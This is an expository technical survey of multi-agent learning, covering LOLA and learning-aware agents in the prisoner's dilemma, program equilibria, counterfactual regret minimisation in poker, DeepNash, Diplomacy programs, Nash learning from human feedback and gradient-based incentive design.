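"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) also tested neural networks in the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins. An agent earns a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate each other's parameters from observed actions, as agents with different owners usually must.

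LOLA assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent assumes it can shape the other without adapting in return. As a result, LOLA agents can move away from a stable fixed point where naive learners would stay.

### Treating the opponent's learning as part of the game

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) removes LOLA's need for the opponent's parameters and learning rule. Its *learning-aware* agent plays a long series of episodes against naive learners, which update their strategies between episodes, and it remembers the whole series. Because the naive learners always update by the same rule, the series is one long game with fixed rules, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

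The difficulty is deciding how much of the later reward to credit to each action. Naive learners base each update on $B$ games played in parallel. One action has only about $1/B$ of the influence on the next update, but that update changes the opponent's behaviour in all $B$ games. Under Meulemans and colleagues' rule, an action receives the credit

$$\frac1B\Big(R_{\text{now}} + \sum_{b=1}^{B} R^{\,b}_{\text{later}}\Big)$$

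where $R_{\text{now}}$ is the remaining reward in the current episode of the same game, and $R^{\,b}_{\text{later}}$ is the reward from all later episodes of game $b$. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, and it needs no second derivatives. An earlier method gave the current episode too much weight, and groups trained with it fell into defection.

The new agents learned *extortion* when they trained only against naive learners. An extortionist makes cooperation the other agent's best choice but keeps most of the gain. In the earlier example, agent 1 could set $q = 0$ and $r = 0.6$. Agent 2's slope in $y$ would then be 0.2, so it would do best by always cooperating. Agent 2 would then average 0.2 per round, while agent 1 would average 1.4.

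Two such extortionists do badly together at first. Each returns only 60% of the other's cooperation, so cooperation dies out. But 60% is above the 50% threshold, so each would gain by cooperating more. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, extortion turned into cooperation when learning-aware agents later trained against each other.

Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because they had no naive learners to observe, so they could not discover that their actions influence how others learn.

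This also explains why LOLA works. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts from its opponent's actual parameters. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the imagined learner still resembles another LOLA agent, so the agent trains against both naive learners and LOLA agents. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA agents look 20 steps ahead, the imagined learner moved too far from its starting point. The agents learned to extort naive learners and did poorly against each other.

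In a two-player version of Cleanup, learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with earlier methods and less often used a beam that freezes the other player.

### Inferring the co-player during play

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents can learn to cooperate without separate naive learners. They trained small recurrent networks that remember all the previous rounds of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a fixed opponent with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. It had to infer which kind of opponent it faced from the opponent's play.

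Weis and colleagues tried two training algorithms. One was a standard reinforcement learning method called advantage actor-critic, which treats the other agent as part of the environment. The other, *predictive policy improvement*, trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. From a history $h$, the agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimates the value $\hat Q(h,a)$ of each action $a$. It then chooses actions with probability

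$$\pi(a\mid h) \propto p(a\mid h)\,e^{\beta\hat Q(h,a)}$$

where $p(a\mid h)$ is the network's prediction of its own action. The predictor starts with 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. In each of 30 phases, the agents play 20,000 new games and then retrain the predictor on everything collected so far.

Both algorithms led to cooperation between the learning agents across ten runs. Weis and colleagues then changed the setup in two ways, and each change led to mutual defection.

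- They told each network at the start who its opponent was, including a fixed opponent's five probabilities.
- They removed the fixed opponents.

Neither case required the networks to work out an opponent's strategy during play. To see why this matters, Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages. They first trained a network only against fixed opponents, and it learned to identify each opponent and adapt to it within a game. They then froze this network and trained a new one against it, which learned extortion. With actor-critic training, the extortionist earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. When two extortionists trained against each other, they became more cooperative.

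A single network can therefore do the jobs that Meulemans and colleagues split between two kinds of agent. It adapts quickly within a game, as a naive learner would, so other agents can shape its behaviour. Its parameters change slowly between games, and training rewards it for shaping others. The result was less stable with actor-critic training, where some pairs of extortionists cooperated at first but later returned to defection.

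The training methods contain no special rule for cooperation, but the researchers chose the mix of opponents, and that choice affects whether the result supports general-purpose training.

Weis and colleagues also define an equilibrium for predictive agents. The parameters $\theta^*$ form a *predictive equilibrium* if, for every agent $i$,

$$\theta_i^* \in \arg\min_{\theta_i}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}(h_i;\theta^*)\,\|\,p_{\theta_i}(h_i)\big)$$

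Here $\mathbb{P}(h_i;\theta^*)$ is the distribution of histories that agent $i$ sees when everyone acts on their current models, and KL measures how badly a model predicts them. At $\theta^*$, no agent can improve its predictions of the play that these models produce. Such a point may not exist for neural networks. Weis and colleagues prove that a first-order version and a mixed version exist if the parameters are bounded and the functions involved are suitably continuous.

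If the predictions are perfect, the agents' behaviour fits a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent plays a best response to its own model, and the model correctly predicts everything that happens in play. It may be wrong about actions that nobody takes. For example, two agents may always cooperate because each model predicts the worst possible payoff after a defection. Neither defects, so neither discovers that defecting would earn 2 instead of 1 with no punishment. Two agents that always defect can meet the definition in the same way, so the equilibrium concept alone doesn't predict whether agents will cooperate.

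### Naive learners with different learning rates

In October 2026, Wolfe and Plotkin showed that purely naive learners can cooperate too. They simulated 2,500 naive learners that all played one another. Each started with random values of $p$ and $q$ and followed the gradient of its average payoff against the whole population.

When every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 but still averaged 0.2, the population approached *generous tit-for-tat*, and average payoffs were close to those of full cooperation. A generous tit-for-tat player almost always returns cooperation and, with these payoffs, forgives about half of all defections.

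At the start, average reciprocity is zero, so all learners begin to cooperate less. Fast learners soon defect almost all the time, while slow learners have hardly changed. Against constant defectors, an agent rarely gets a chance to return cooperation, so $p$ has little effect on its payoff. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, $q$ then falls 999 times as fast as $p$. Slow learners stop forgiving but keep returning cooperation, and some of them become tit-for-tat players. If enough of these survive, cooperating starts to increase an agent's payoff, first for agents that already reciprocate and later for the defectors.

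Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates after forgiveness had disappeared. A population that had started with varied rates still reached cooperation after they gave every learner the same low rate, and one that had started with equal rates still ended in defection after they varied the rates. The outcome therefore depends on how much reciprocity survives the first phase.

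Varied rates also help a population recover from disturbances. Generous tit-for-tat players have a reciprocity of exactly one half, so an opponent earns the same whatever it does, and a small disturbance can upset the balance. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 500 disturbances of each kind of population. Every learner eventually went back to returning cooperation almost every time when rates varied, but none did when rates were equal.

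In the model, strategies can depend only on the opponent's last action, and each learner receives its exact gradient against everyone. Results varied from run to run in groups of ten. In a large population, small random noise in the updates can replace varied learning rates, but two noisy learners on their own still end up defecting.

Like Weis and colleagues' agents, these learners need varied opponents in order to cooperate. Weis and colleagues built that variety into training, but here it comes from random starting strategies, and slow learning preserves it.

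### Agents that read each other's code

Agents don't have to infer each other's strategies if they can inspect them. In a *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before acting. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a program could cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting something else, because any change leads the other program to defect. However, even an extra space in one player's code would end cooperation.

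Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with numbers that gradient descent can adjust. Each of two agents sets a parameter $\theta_i$ and cooperates with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i+\gamma\theta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the other agent's parameter and the coupling $\gamma$ measures how strongly each responds to the other.

Take the one-shot game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and start both parameters at zero, so that each agent cooperates half the time. An agent's payoff then has slope −1.5 in its own probability of cooperating and 3.5 in the other's. A small increase in $\theta_1$ raises agent 1's probability by a quarter as much and agent 2's by $\gamma/4$ times as much. Agent 1's slope in $\theta_1$ is therefore

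$$\tfrac14(-1.5 + 3.5\gamma)$$

Selfish gradient ascent from this point leads towards cooperation if $\gamma$ is above 3/7. In the game where an agent gives up 1 so that the other gains 2, the threshold is one half, the same as for reciprocity. For both gradient ascent and reciprocity in this game, an agent's cooperation must bring back at least half as much cooperation from the other.

Gradient training can move towards cooperation even if full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues limit the parameters to between −5 and 5. With $\gamma = 1.5$, neither agent gains by changing its parameters when both are at 5. With $\gamma = 0.7$, an agent that switches to −5 cooperates only 18% of the time, while the other still cooperates 82% of the time. The first agent then earns about 3.9 instead of 3, but a small change in its parameters would not reveal this gain.

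Todorov and colleagues also let small neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other. The networks learned to cooperate when this coupling started at 1.5, but not reliably when it started at zero. The designers therefore had to supply the mechanism that made cooperation advantageous.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the strategies as ordinary programs, because real networks have too many parameters for other agents to read. In the paper's method, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, OpenAI's o4-mini receives the opponent's source code and writes a program to play against it. The method tests the program for errors and runs it in the game, and the model uses the results to revise it. The two agents take turns, and the method returns the pair of programs with the highest total payoff.

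In three small coordination games, the programs found the best joint outcome within one update. Their results were unstable in a harder task where two agents must collect food together on a grid. All four tasks reward cooperation, so they don't test what happens when code-reading agents have conflicting goals. Choosing the pair with the highest total also requires a developer who controls both.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) adapts PSRO in a similar way. A language model is given the opponents' source code, or a summary if there are too many opponents, and writes a best response to them.

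### The grain-of-truth problem

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, a second-order LOLA agent assumes a LOLA opponent, and each higher-order agent assumes an opponent one order below its own. Two agents of the same order therefore each have the wrong model of the other, however high the order.

A more flexible agent could start with a list of possible opponents, give each a probability and update these as it watches the game. For this to work, the agent must give the opponent's actual strategy a positive probability, a condition called a *grain of truth*. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if all agents' beliefs meet this condition and each agent plays a best response to its beliefs, repeated play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

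The condition is hard to meet when the opponent reasons in the same way. Suppose both agents list only strategies that react to the previous round. The best response to such a list depends on the whole history, because the agent has to work out which strategy it faces, so neither agent's real strategy is on the other's list. Adding these strategies to the lists changes the best responses, and the new ones may be missing too. The predictors in Weis and colleagues' experiment start with this problem because they first train on opponents that remember one round and then play against networks that remember the whole game.

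Letting an agent read its opponent's strategy doesn't remove the circularity. Lin and colleagues point out that a network able to read another network's parameters would have to become larger as the other did, and the other would then have to become larger in turn.

Some programs can use mathematical logic to cooperate even when each one's choice depends on the other's. FairBot, which Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots both cooperate because Löb's theorem implies that each can find this proof.

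In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein gave a theoretical solution for agents that learn from experience. They constructed a set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. The construction relies on a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The oracle may answer at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. The construction shows that agents can consistently model one another, but it isn't a practical way to train networks.

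Predictive policy improvement retrains each agent's model on the games the agent plays. The model only needs to be accurate about situations that come up in those games, so it may fail when an agent tries something new or meets an unfamiliar opponent.

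## Choosing agent model, solution concept and algorithm together

The repeated prisoner's dilemma can end in defection, extortion or cooperation, depending on what each learner assumes about the other. A designer therefore can't predict the outcome of training from the payoffs alone. One proposal is to choose the agent model, solution concept and training algorithm together instead of following one objective.

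1. Agents with conflicting goals usually have no common objective that preserves their incentives.
2. If each agent follows its own gradient, training need not make progress towards anything.
3. No solution concept is at once strong, certain to exist and efficient to compute in every game.
4. Which solutions agents can reach, and which are worth reaching, depends on what the agents know and how they learn.

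If these hold, a combination of agent model, solution concept and algorithm that works in one game may fail in another, and a designer can't settle any of the three without considering the other two.

Exceptions include teams with a single owner, strongly monotone games and games whose structure makes equilibria easy to find. So the premises show only that no single method has a guarantee for every game, and an untailored method may still work in the game a designer cares about.

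A small game illustrates why the right choice depends on the other agent. It comes from Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Row: down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Row earns 1 more by playing down than up, whatever Column does. But if Row always plays down, an attentive Column learns to play left and Row gets 2, whereas if Row keeps playing up, Column learns to play right and Row gets 3. Playing down is therefore best against an opponent that never changes, but a patient Row can do better by playing up against one that learns. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning and teaching are inseparable when there are several agents. They see no reason to assume in advance that successful single-agent techniques will carry over.

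The agent model also affects how fast an algorithm works. Against arbitrary opponents, even the best algorithm's regret can grow in proportion to $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. Daskalakis notes that if all the agents use a suitable optimistic method, each agent's regret grows only as a power of $\log T$. Making regret per round 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds in the first case but, ignoring logarithmic factors, only about 100 times as many in the second.

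### Daskalakis's five warnings

Daskalakis, in *Game Theory & Machine Learning*, gives five warnings about applying current methods to several agents:

- Standard training does not produce strategic behaviour.
- People can manipulate naively trained models. For example, researchers made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle.
- Agents trained in isolation can behave badly together, as the colluding pricing programs did.
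- Gradient descent struggles when several agents use it at once.
- Game theory itself may break, because equilibria may not exist when utilities are not concave.

Some of these warnings are better supported than others. The distance game proves that a pure equilibrium may not exist. Whether standard training produces strategic behaviour is an empirical question, and the answer can depend on the models and their opponents. Ordinary Q-learning did produce it in the pricing programs, which learned to punish price cuts. Weis and colleagues' networks also learned to cooperate through ordinary reinforcement learning once their opponents varied enough.

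Daskalakis's conclusion was more cautious in 2023 than in 2021. According to notes on his 2021 talk, *Equilibrium Computation and the Foundations of Deep Learning*, he concluded that researchers cannot base multi-agent deep learning on the single-agent method. His slides labelled this stronger version a debatable opinion too.

Daskalakis describes the alternative more specifically in the earlier slides, where he asks for more work on modelling the setting, choosing the learning model, deciding which objectives and solutions are meaningful, and designing the algorithm. The first two together make up an agent model. He cites the Go program AlphaGo and the poker program Libratus as successes of this kind. He says neither is "blindfolded GD", because AlphaGo adds tree search and Libratus adds regret minimisation.

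### What the learning is for

Shoham and colleagues started by asking why anyone wants agents to learn. They found that researchers often did not state their purpose, which made results hard to compare, and they identified five research agendas.

| Agenda | Question | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Can a learning rule compute something about a game, such as an equilibrium? | An accurate answer |
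| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations learn around other learners? | A match with observed behaviour |
| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another? | No agent gains by switching to another rule |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should controllers with a shared goal learn? | A high joint reward for the resources used |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent learn in order to earn a high reward? | A high reward against a stated class of opponents |

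An algorithm can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. Fictitious play, for instance, finds equilibria of zero-sum games, but that is no evidence that people learn this way. An equilibrium test is of little use for a team of robots, because the robots can't deviate from their programming.

Shoham and colleagues object to inventing a learning rule and checking whether it converges to an equilibrium without explaining why convergence matters. A program that plays for money belongs to the non-cooperative agenda, where the aim is to earn reward. Computing an equilibrium and playing it serves that aim in two-player zero-sum games, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. That guarantee no longer holds in games with more players or partly shared interests.

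### Poker and counterfactual regret minimisation

A successful system shows that one combination of agent model, solution concept and algorithm works, but not that a simpler combination would have failed. The most informative cases are therefore those where somebody changed one of the three and the result got worse.

Designers of two-player poker programs usually assume that the opponent could be anybody and might even know the program's strategy. So they aim for a Nash equilibrium and use *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), an algorithm that Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007.

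Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a player must act the same way in all situations that look the same to them. These situations form an *information set*. A player's utility is not concave in the probabilities they choose at each information set, because if they bet with probability $p$ and later bet again with probability $q$, the payoff depends on the product $pq$. Daskalakis points out that a change of variables makes such games concave. If the player instead chooses $p$ and $s = pq$, with $s$ between 0 and $p$, the payoff is linear in both. Poker therefore has the kind of hidden structure that algorithms might exploit despite the hardness results.

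CFR uses this structure by keeping a separate record of regret at every information set. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. All players start by choosing every action with equal probability, and each round has three steps.

First, the algorithm calculates what each action $a$ is worth at each information set $I$:

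$$v(I,a) = \sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h)\,u_i(h,a)$$

Here $h$ is one of the situations in $I$, and $u_i(h,a)$ is player $i$'s average payoff after choosing $a$ there. The weight $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the other players' actions lead to $h$. The value is called "counterfactual" because this weight leaves out player $i$'s own earlier actions, as if the player had deliberately steered towards $I$.

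Second, the algorithm subtracts the value of the current mixture of actions from $v(I,a)$. The difference is the regret for not having chosen $a$, which the algorithm adds to a running total $R(I,a)$.

Third, it sets the next strategy $\sigma$ by *regret matching*, which gives each action a probability proportional to its positive regret:

$$\sigma(I,a) = \frac{\max(R(I,a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R(I,b),0)}$$

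If no total is positive, all actions again get equal probability. After the last round, the algorithm returns each player's average strategy. At each information set, this average gives more weight to rounds in which the player's own strategy was more likely to reach that set.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's external regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the player's information sets, if players remember their own past actions and observations. Each of these positive regrets grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, so the player's external regret per round shrinks to zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium.

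A one-bet poker game is an example of this. Both players put 1 in the pot. Player 2 holds a middling card, and player 1's card is equally likely to be better or worse. Player 1 can check, in which case the better card wins the pot, or bet another 1. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and lose 1, or call and win or lose 2. At the equilibrium, player 1 always bets with the good card and bluffs with the bad card one third of the time, and player 2 calls two thirds of the time. CFR begins as follows.

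| Round | Player 1 bluffs with the bad card | Player 2 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% |
| 4 to 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 40% |

In round 1, bluffing with the bad card would lose 0.5 on average and checking loses 1, so player 1 bluffs every time in round 2. Player 2 does better by calling, so bluffing then loses more than checking, and player 1 soon stops. Player 2 doesn't start folding until round 7, because its regret for folding first has to rise from −1.25 to above zero. The strategies keep swinging, but their averages approach bluffing one third of the time and calling two thirds of the time.

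CFR has worked well in real poker. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a variant of it to compute a strategy for two-player poker with fixed bet sizes that was within a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand of perfect play. Two years later, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of the no-limit game. It used CFR to compute a strategy for a simplified version of the game, then worked out more detailed solutions for the situations that came up during play.

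Changing any of the three choices would undo the guarantee. If the algorithm returned its latest strategy instead of the average, player 2 might call every bet, as in rounds 2 to 6, and an opponent who never bluffed would win 0.5 per hand instead of the one third they would win at equilibrium. If the target were the best response to an opponent who never bluffs, player 2 would always fold, and a new opponent could win 1 per hand by always betting. With three or more players, the average strategies might not form an equilibrium.

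Brown and Sandholm tried that last change in 2019. Their six-player poker program, Pluribus, also learned by CFR in self-play, and it won about 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand against professionals over 10,000 hands. A method can therefore work well even when the conditions of its theorem aren't met, at least in a game like poker, where players have little chance to cooperate.

### Stratego

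Stratego is also a two-player zero-sum game with hidden information, so the agent model and target from poker still make sense. But each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the game has about $10^{535}$ possible states, far too many for CFR to visit. In 2022 Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind published DeepNash, which uses a neural network to choose moves. CFR's averaging step is hard to apply to networks, because averaging their parameters doesn't average their strategies. So the team needed an algorithm whose latest network is itself close to an equilibrium.

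The algorithm *regularised Nash dynamics* works in stages. Each stage fixes a reference strategy for each player. A player loses points for making an action more likely than in their reference strategy, and the opponent gains those points, so the game remains zero-sum. This penalty damps the cycling, and the players' strategies converge. Those strategies become the references for the next stage.

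The $xy$ game gives a simplified picture. Let the references be $x_r$ and $y_r$, and add squared penalties to the losses:

$$xy + \tfrac{\mu}{2}(x-x_r)^2, \qquad -xy + \tfrac{\mu}{2}(y-y_r)^2$$

This game is strongly monotone, so plain gradient play with small steps converges. Setting both slopes to zero gives an equilibrium whose squared distance from the origin is $\mu^2/(1+\mu^2)$ times that of the reference point. With $\mu = 1$, every stage halves the squared distance. Each complete stage is in effect one step of the proximal point method, with $\eta = 1/\mu$.

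DeepNash won 84% of its ranked games against expert players on the Gravon website and reached the top three there, without searching ahead during play. In the simplified version, the players would spiral outwards without the penalty, and with a fixed reference they would stop at 71% of their original distance from the equilibrium. The convergence proof covers an idealised form of the dynamics rather than large networks, so the match results are the main evidence that the full system works.

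### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is the clearest test of the agent model, because researchers used similar methods on two versions of the game. In the standard game, seven players command armies on a map of Europe and need allies to do well. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained programs by self-play, without any human games. Their program for a two-player version was better than top human players. In the seven-player version, self-play produced a style of play that was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as evidence that the game has several equilibria, and that self-play alone may not find one compatible with how people play.

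In the two-café example, suppose each friend gets 1 for meeting the other, and people in this town choose the left café 90% of the time. Two programs that learn only from each other may settle on the right café. That is a good equilibrium between the two of them, but either program would then fail to meet a person from the town 90% of the time.

Bakhtin and colleagues changed the target in 2022. They trained a network to imitate human players, and then subtracted a penalty from each agent's utility for departing from the imitation $\tau$. If $Q(a)$ is the average value of an action $a$, the best strategy under this penalty is

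$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

In the equilibrium they sought, every agent plays this way. The larger $\lambda$ is, the closer play stays to the human pattern. In the café example, with $\lambda = 1$, two programs that repeatedly apply the formula end up at the left café about 96% of the time, wherever they start. With $\lambda = 0.1$, two programs that start at the right café stay there. The penalty can therefore select an equilibrium only if it is strong enough, but if it is too strong, the program copies people's mistakes.

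Bakhtin and colleagues' algorithm combined reinforcement learning with a regret-minimising search before each move. They also let $\lambda$ vary between the modelled players, because people differ in how well they play. They entered two versions of the program, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people and no negotiation. Both versions had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero, published the same year, used a related method and also negotiated in writing. It scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games.

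Neither program's strategy has a worst-case guarantee. With seven players, even an exact Nash strategy would not protect a program against an alliance of the other six. The target makes sense only because the program will face people who play roughly as the imitation network predicts. It could be a poor choice against opponents with different conventions.

### Nash learning from human feedback

The same three choices come up in training language models. Zheng's *Efficient Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation in Non-Concave Games* lists aligning models with human preferences among machine-learning problems that are implicitly games.

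In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a *reward model* that gives each answer a score. The probability that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. Training then raises the language model's average score, so the whole problem becomes a single objective.

But a group's preferences may not fit any set of scores. Suppose a third of people rank three answers $A, B, C$, another third rank them $B, C, A$, and the rest rank them $C, A, B$. Two thirds of people then prefer $A$ to $B$, two thirds prefer $B$ to $C$, and two thirds prefer $C$ to $A$. If developers fit a reward model to equally many comparisons of each pair, it gives all three answers the same score. Always answering $A$ then scores as well as any other choice, although two thirds of people would rather have $C$. If developers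 collect more comparisons of $A$ with $B$ than of either other pair, $A$'s score rises above $B$'s, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*. Two imaginary players each choose a policy for answering, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other's. The agent model is a fixed table or network of pairwise preferences. The target is a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, this policy gives each answer a third of the time.

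Simple self-play could cycle here, as in rock-paper-scissors. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, therefore has the current policy compete against a blend $\tilde\pi_t$ of itself and the original language model. It then updates the policy to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}$$

where $P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)$ is the probability that people prefer answer $y$ to one drawn from the blend. They proved that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game that penalises departures from the original model, and they demonstrated the method on text summarisation. The proof treats the policy as a table of probabilities, and a large language model only approximates that.

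Equilibrium is also a debatable target here. If 51% of people prefer $A$, 49% prefer $B$, and these are the only answers, the unpenalised equilibrium is to answer $A$ every time. A designer who wants to serve both groups would have to treat them as separate agents and look for a compromise between them, which changes both the agent model and the solution concept.

### Algorithms found by language models

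The choice of algorithm can now be automated. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the parts of CFR that accumulate regret, set the next strategy and calculate the average strategy. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites code, and the versions with the best test results tend to be kept. They instructed the language model to reduce *exploitability*, which here is the average amount a player could gain by switching to a best response.

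AlphaEvolve produced an algorithm called VAD-CFR after a search that used four small games. Li and colleagues compared VAD-CFR with well-known versions of CFR on these games and 14 others, including types of poker, Liar's Dice and Battleship. It had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and was in the top three on the rest.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the algorithm to find out which ones mattered. The most important was a delay before averaging. VAD-CFR ran for 1,000 rounds and averaged its strategies over only the last 500, so the early swings did not affect the result. Without the delay, its final strategies on the 14 new games were typically about 100 times as exploitable. Discounting negative regret quickly also helped. In the one-bet poker game, this would let player 2 start folding sooner after player 1 stops bluffing.

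Some of AlphaEvolve's other additions helped mainly on the four games used in its search. Li and colleagues dropped them and wrote a simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR. It was typically about six times as exploitable as VAD-CFR on those four games but about 24% less exploitable on new games. They also applied the search to PSRO, where it found new ways to mix the strategies on each player's list.

The search automated only the choice of algorithm. Li and colleagues chose exploitability as the target and supplied the complete rules of every game. Calculating exploitability exactly requires going through the whole game, so they used only games with fewer than 350,000 information sets. They report one search run and have no convergence proof for the new algorithms. The new algorithms reached low exploitability even in the test games with three or four players, where CFR has no general guarantee of finding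 an equilibrium. In a general-sum negotiation, however, low exploitability would be a poor target on its own, since mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma has an exploitability of zero.

### Designing the game by gradient descent

So far the rules of the game have been fixed. A government that sets a tax or a company that runs a marketplace can change the rules, and has one objective of its own. In Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, the designer solves

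$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\mathcal L(\sigma^*,\theta,\omega)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sigma^* \text{ is an equilibrium of } G(\theta,\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ describes the situation, $\theta$ contains the parameters of a network that sets the rules, $G$ is the resulting game and $\mathcal L$ is the designer's loss. The agents' goals still conflict, but only within the constraint, and the designer can train by gradient descent on the single loss $\mathcal L$.

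To train a network that sets a game's rules using gradients, the designer needs to know how the equilibrium changes when the rules change slightly. Thoma and colleagues use a *differentiable equilibrium block*, a pre-trained network that maps a game's payoffs to an equilibrium. Two earlier papers, one led by Marris, introduced ways to train such networks. During training, the gradient of the designer's objective passes backwards through this block to the network that sets the rules.

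For the constraint, Thoma and colleagues use approximate correlated or coarse correlated equilibria, from which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Nash equilibria would be a bad choice because they are hard to compute, a game can have several, and they can appear or vanish as the rules change. Approximate equilibria of either kind form a convex set, so exactly one has the highest *entropy*, meaning it is the most random. For any positive $\varepsilon$, this equilibrium changes smoothly with the payoffs almost everywhere.

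The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why the approximation helps. Suppose the designer fines each agent for defecting. In an exact equilibrium, both agents always defect if the fine is below 1 and always cooperate if it is above 2. Raising the fine slightly from zero doesn't change their behaviour, so the designer has no gradient to follow. In the most random correlated equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each agent cooperates about 10% of the time without a fine and about 20% with a fine of 0.5, so the designer can tell that raising the fine helps.

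Thoma and colleagues applied the method to writing contracts for several workers, scheduling jobs on machines and finding payoffs that explain observed behaviour. For each task, one network handled games with two to sixteen actions per player.

The designer's single objective depends on an accurate prediction of what the agents will do. Thoma and colleagues justify correlated equilibria by noting that a designer can send the agents a shared signal, and that no-regret learners can reach such equilibria through their shared history. But learners need not reach the most random of these equilibria. With a fine of 0.5, agents that follow their own gradients still learn to defect every time, although in the approximate equilibrium they cooperate a fifth of the time. A designer would have to test the finished rules on the kind of learners that will be subject to them.

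## The objection that general-purpose training is enough

Weis and colleagues' networks learned to cooperate although nobody specified which equilibrium training should reach. A sceptic might conclude that large networks, varied opponents and plain reinforcement learning may be enough to produce strategic behaviour, and that solution concepts may come to matter as little to engineers as grammar rules now do in machine translation.

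Richard Sutton made the historical argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, and general methods that used more computation eventually overtook those programs. OpenAI Five suggests that the pattern extends to games with several agents. It learned Dota 2 with a general-purpose algorithm, playing about 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against past versions. In 2019 it beat the world champions and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

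But "good strategic behaviour" can mean at least three things: that an agent beats the opponents it typically meets, that no opponent can reliably beat it, or that a group of such agents gets good results when their interests partly agree. OpenAI Five's record supports only the claim about typical opponents.

### Policy gradients against game-theoretic algorithms

The best evidence that general training can also produce agents that resist strong opponents comes from *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025). A *policy gradient* method lets a network play, then increases the probability of actions that did better than expected. The most common version, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour. Because self-play with such methods can cycle, researchers had built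 special algorithms for games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had looked bad in earlier comparisons only because nobody had tuned it properly.

Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability, which in these games is what a perfect opponent would win on average. Earlier studies mostly calculated it in tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. The team wrote software that calculates it exactly for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets. One is Liar's Dice, and the other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's pieces.

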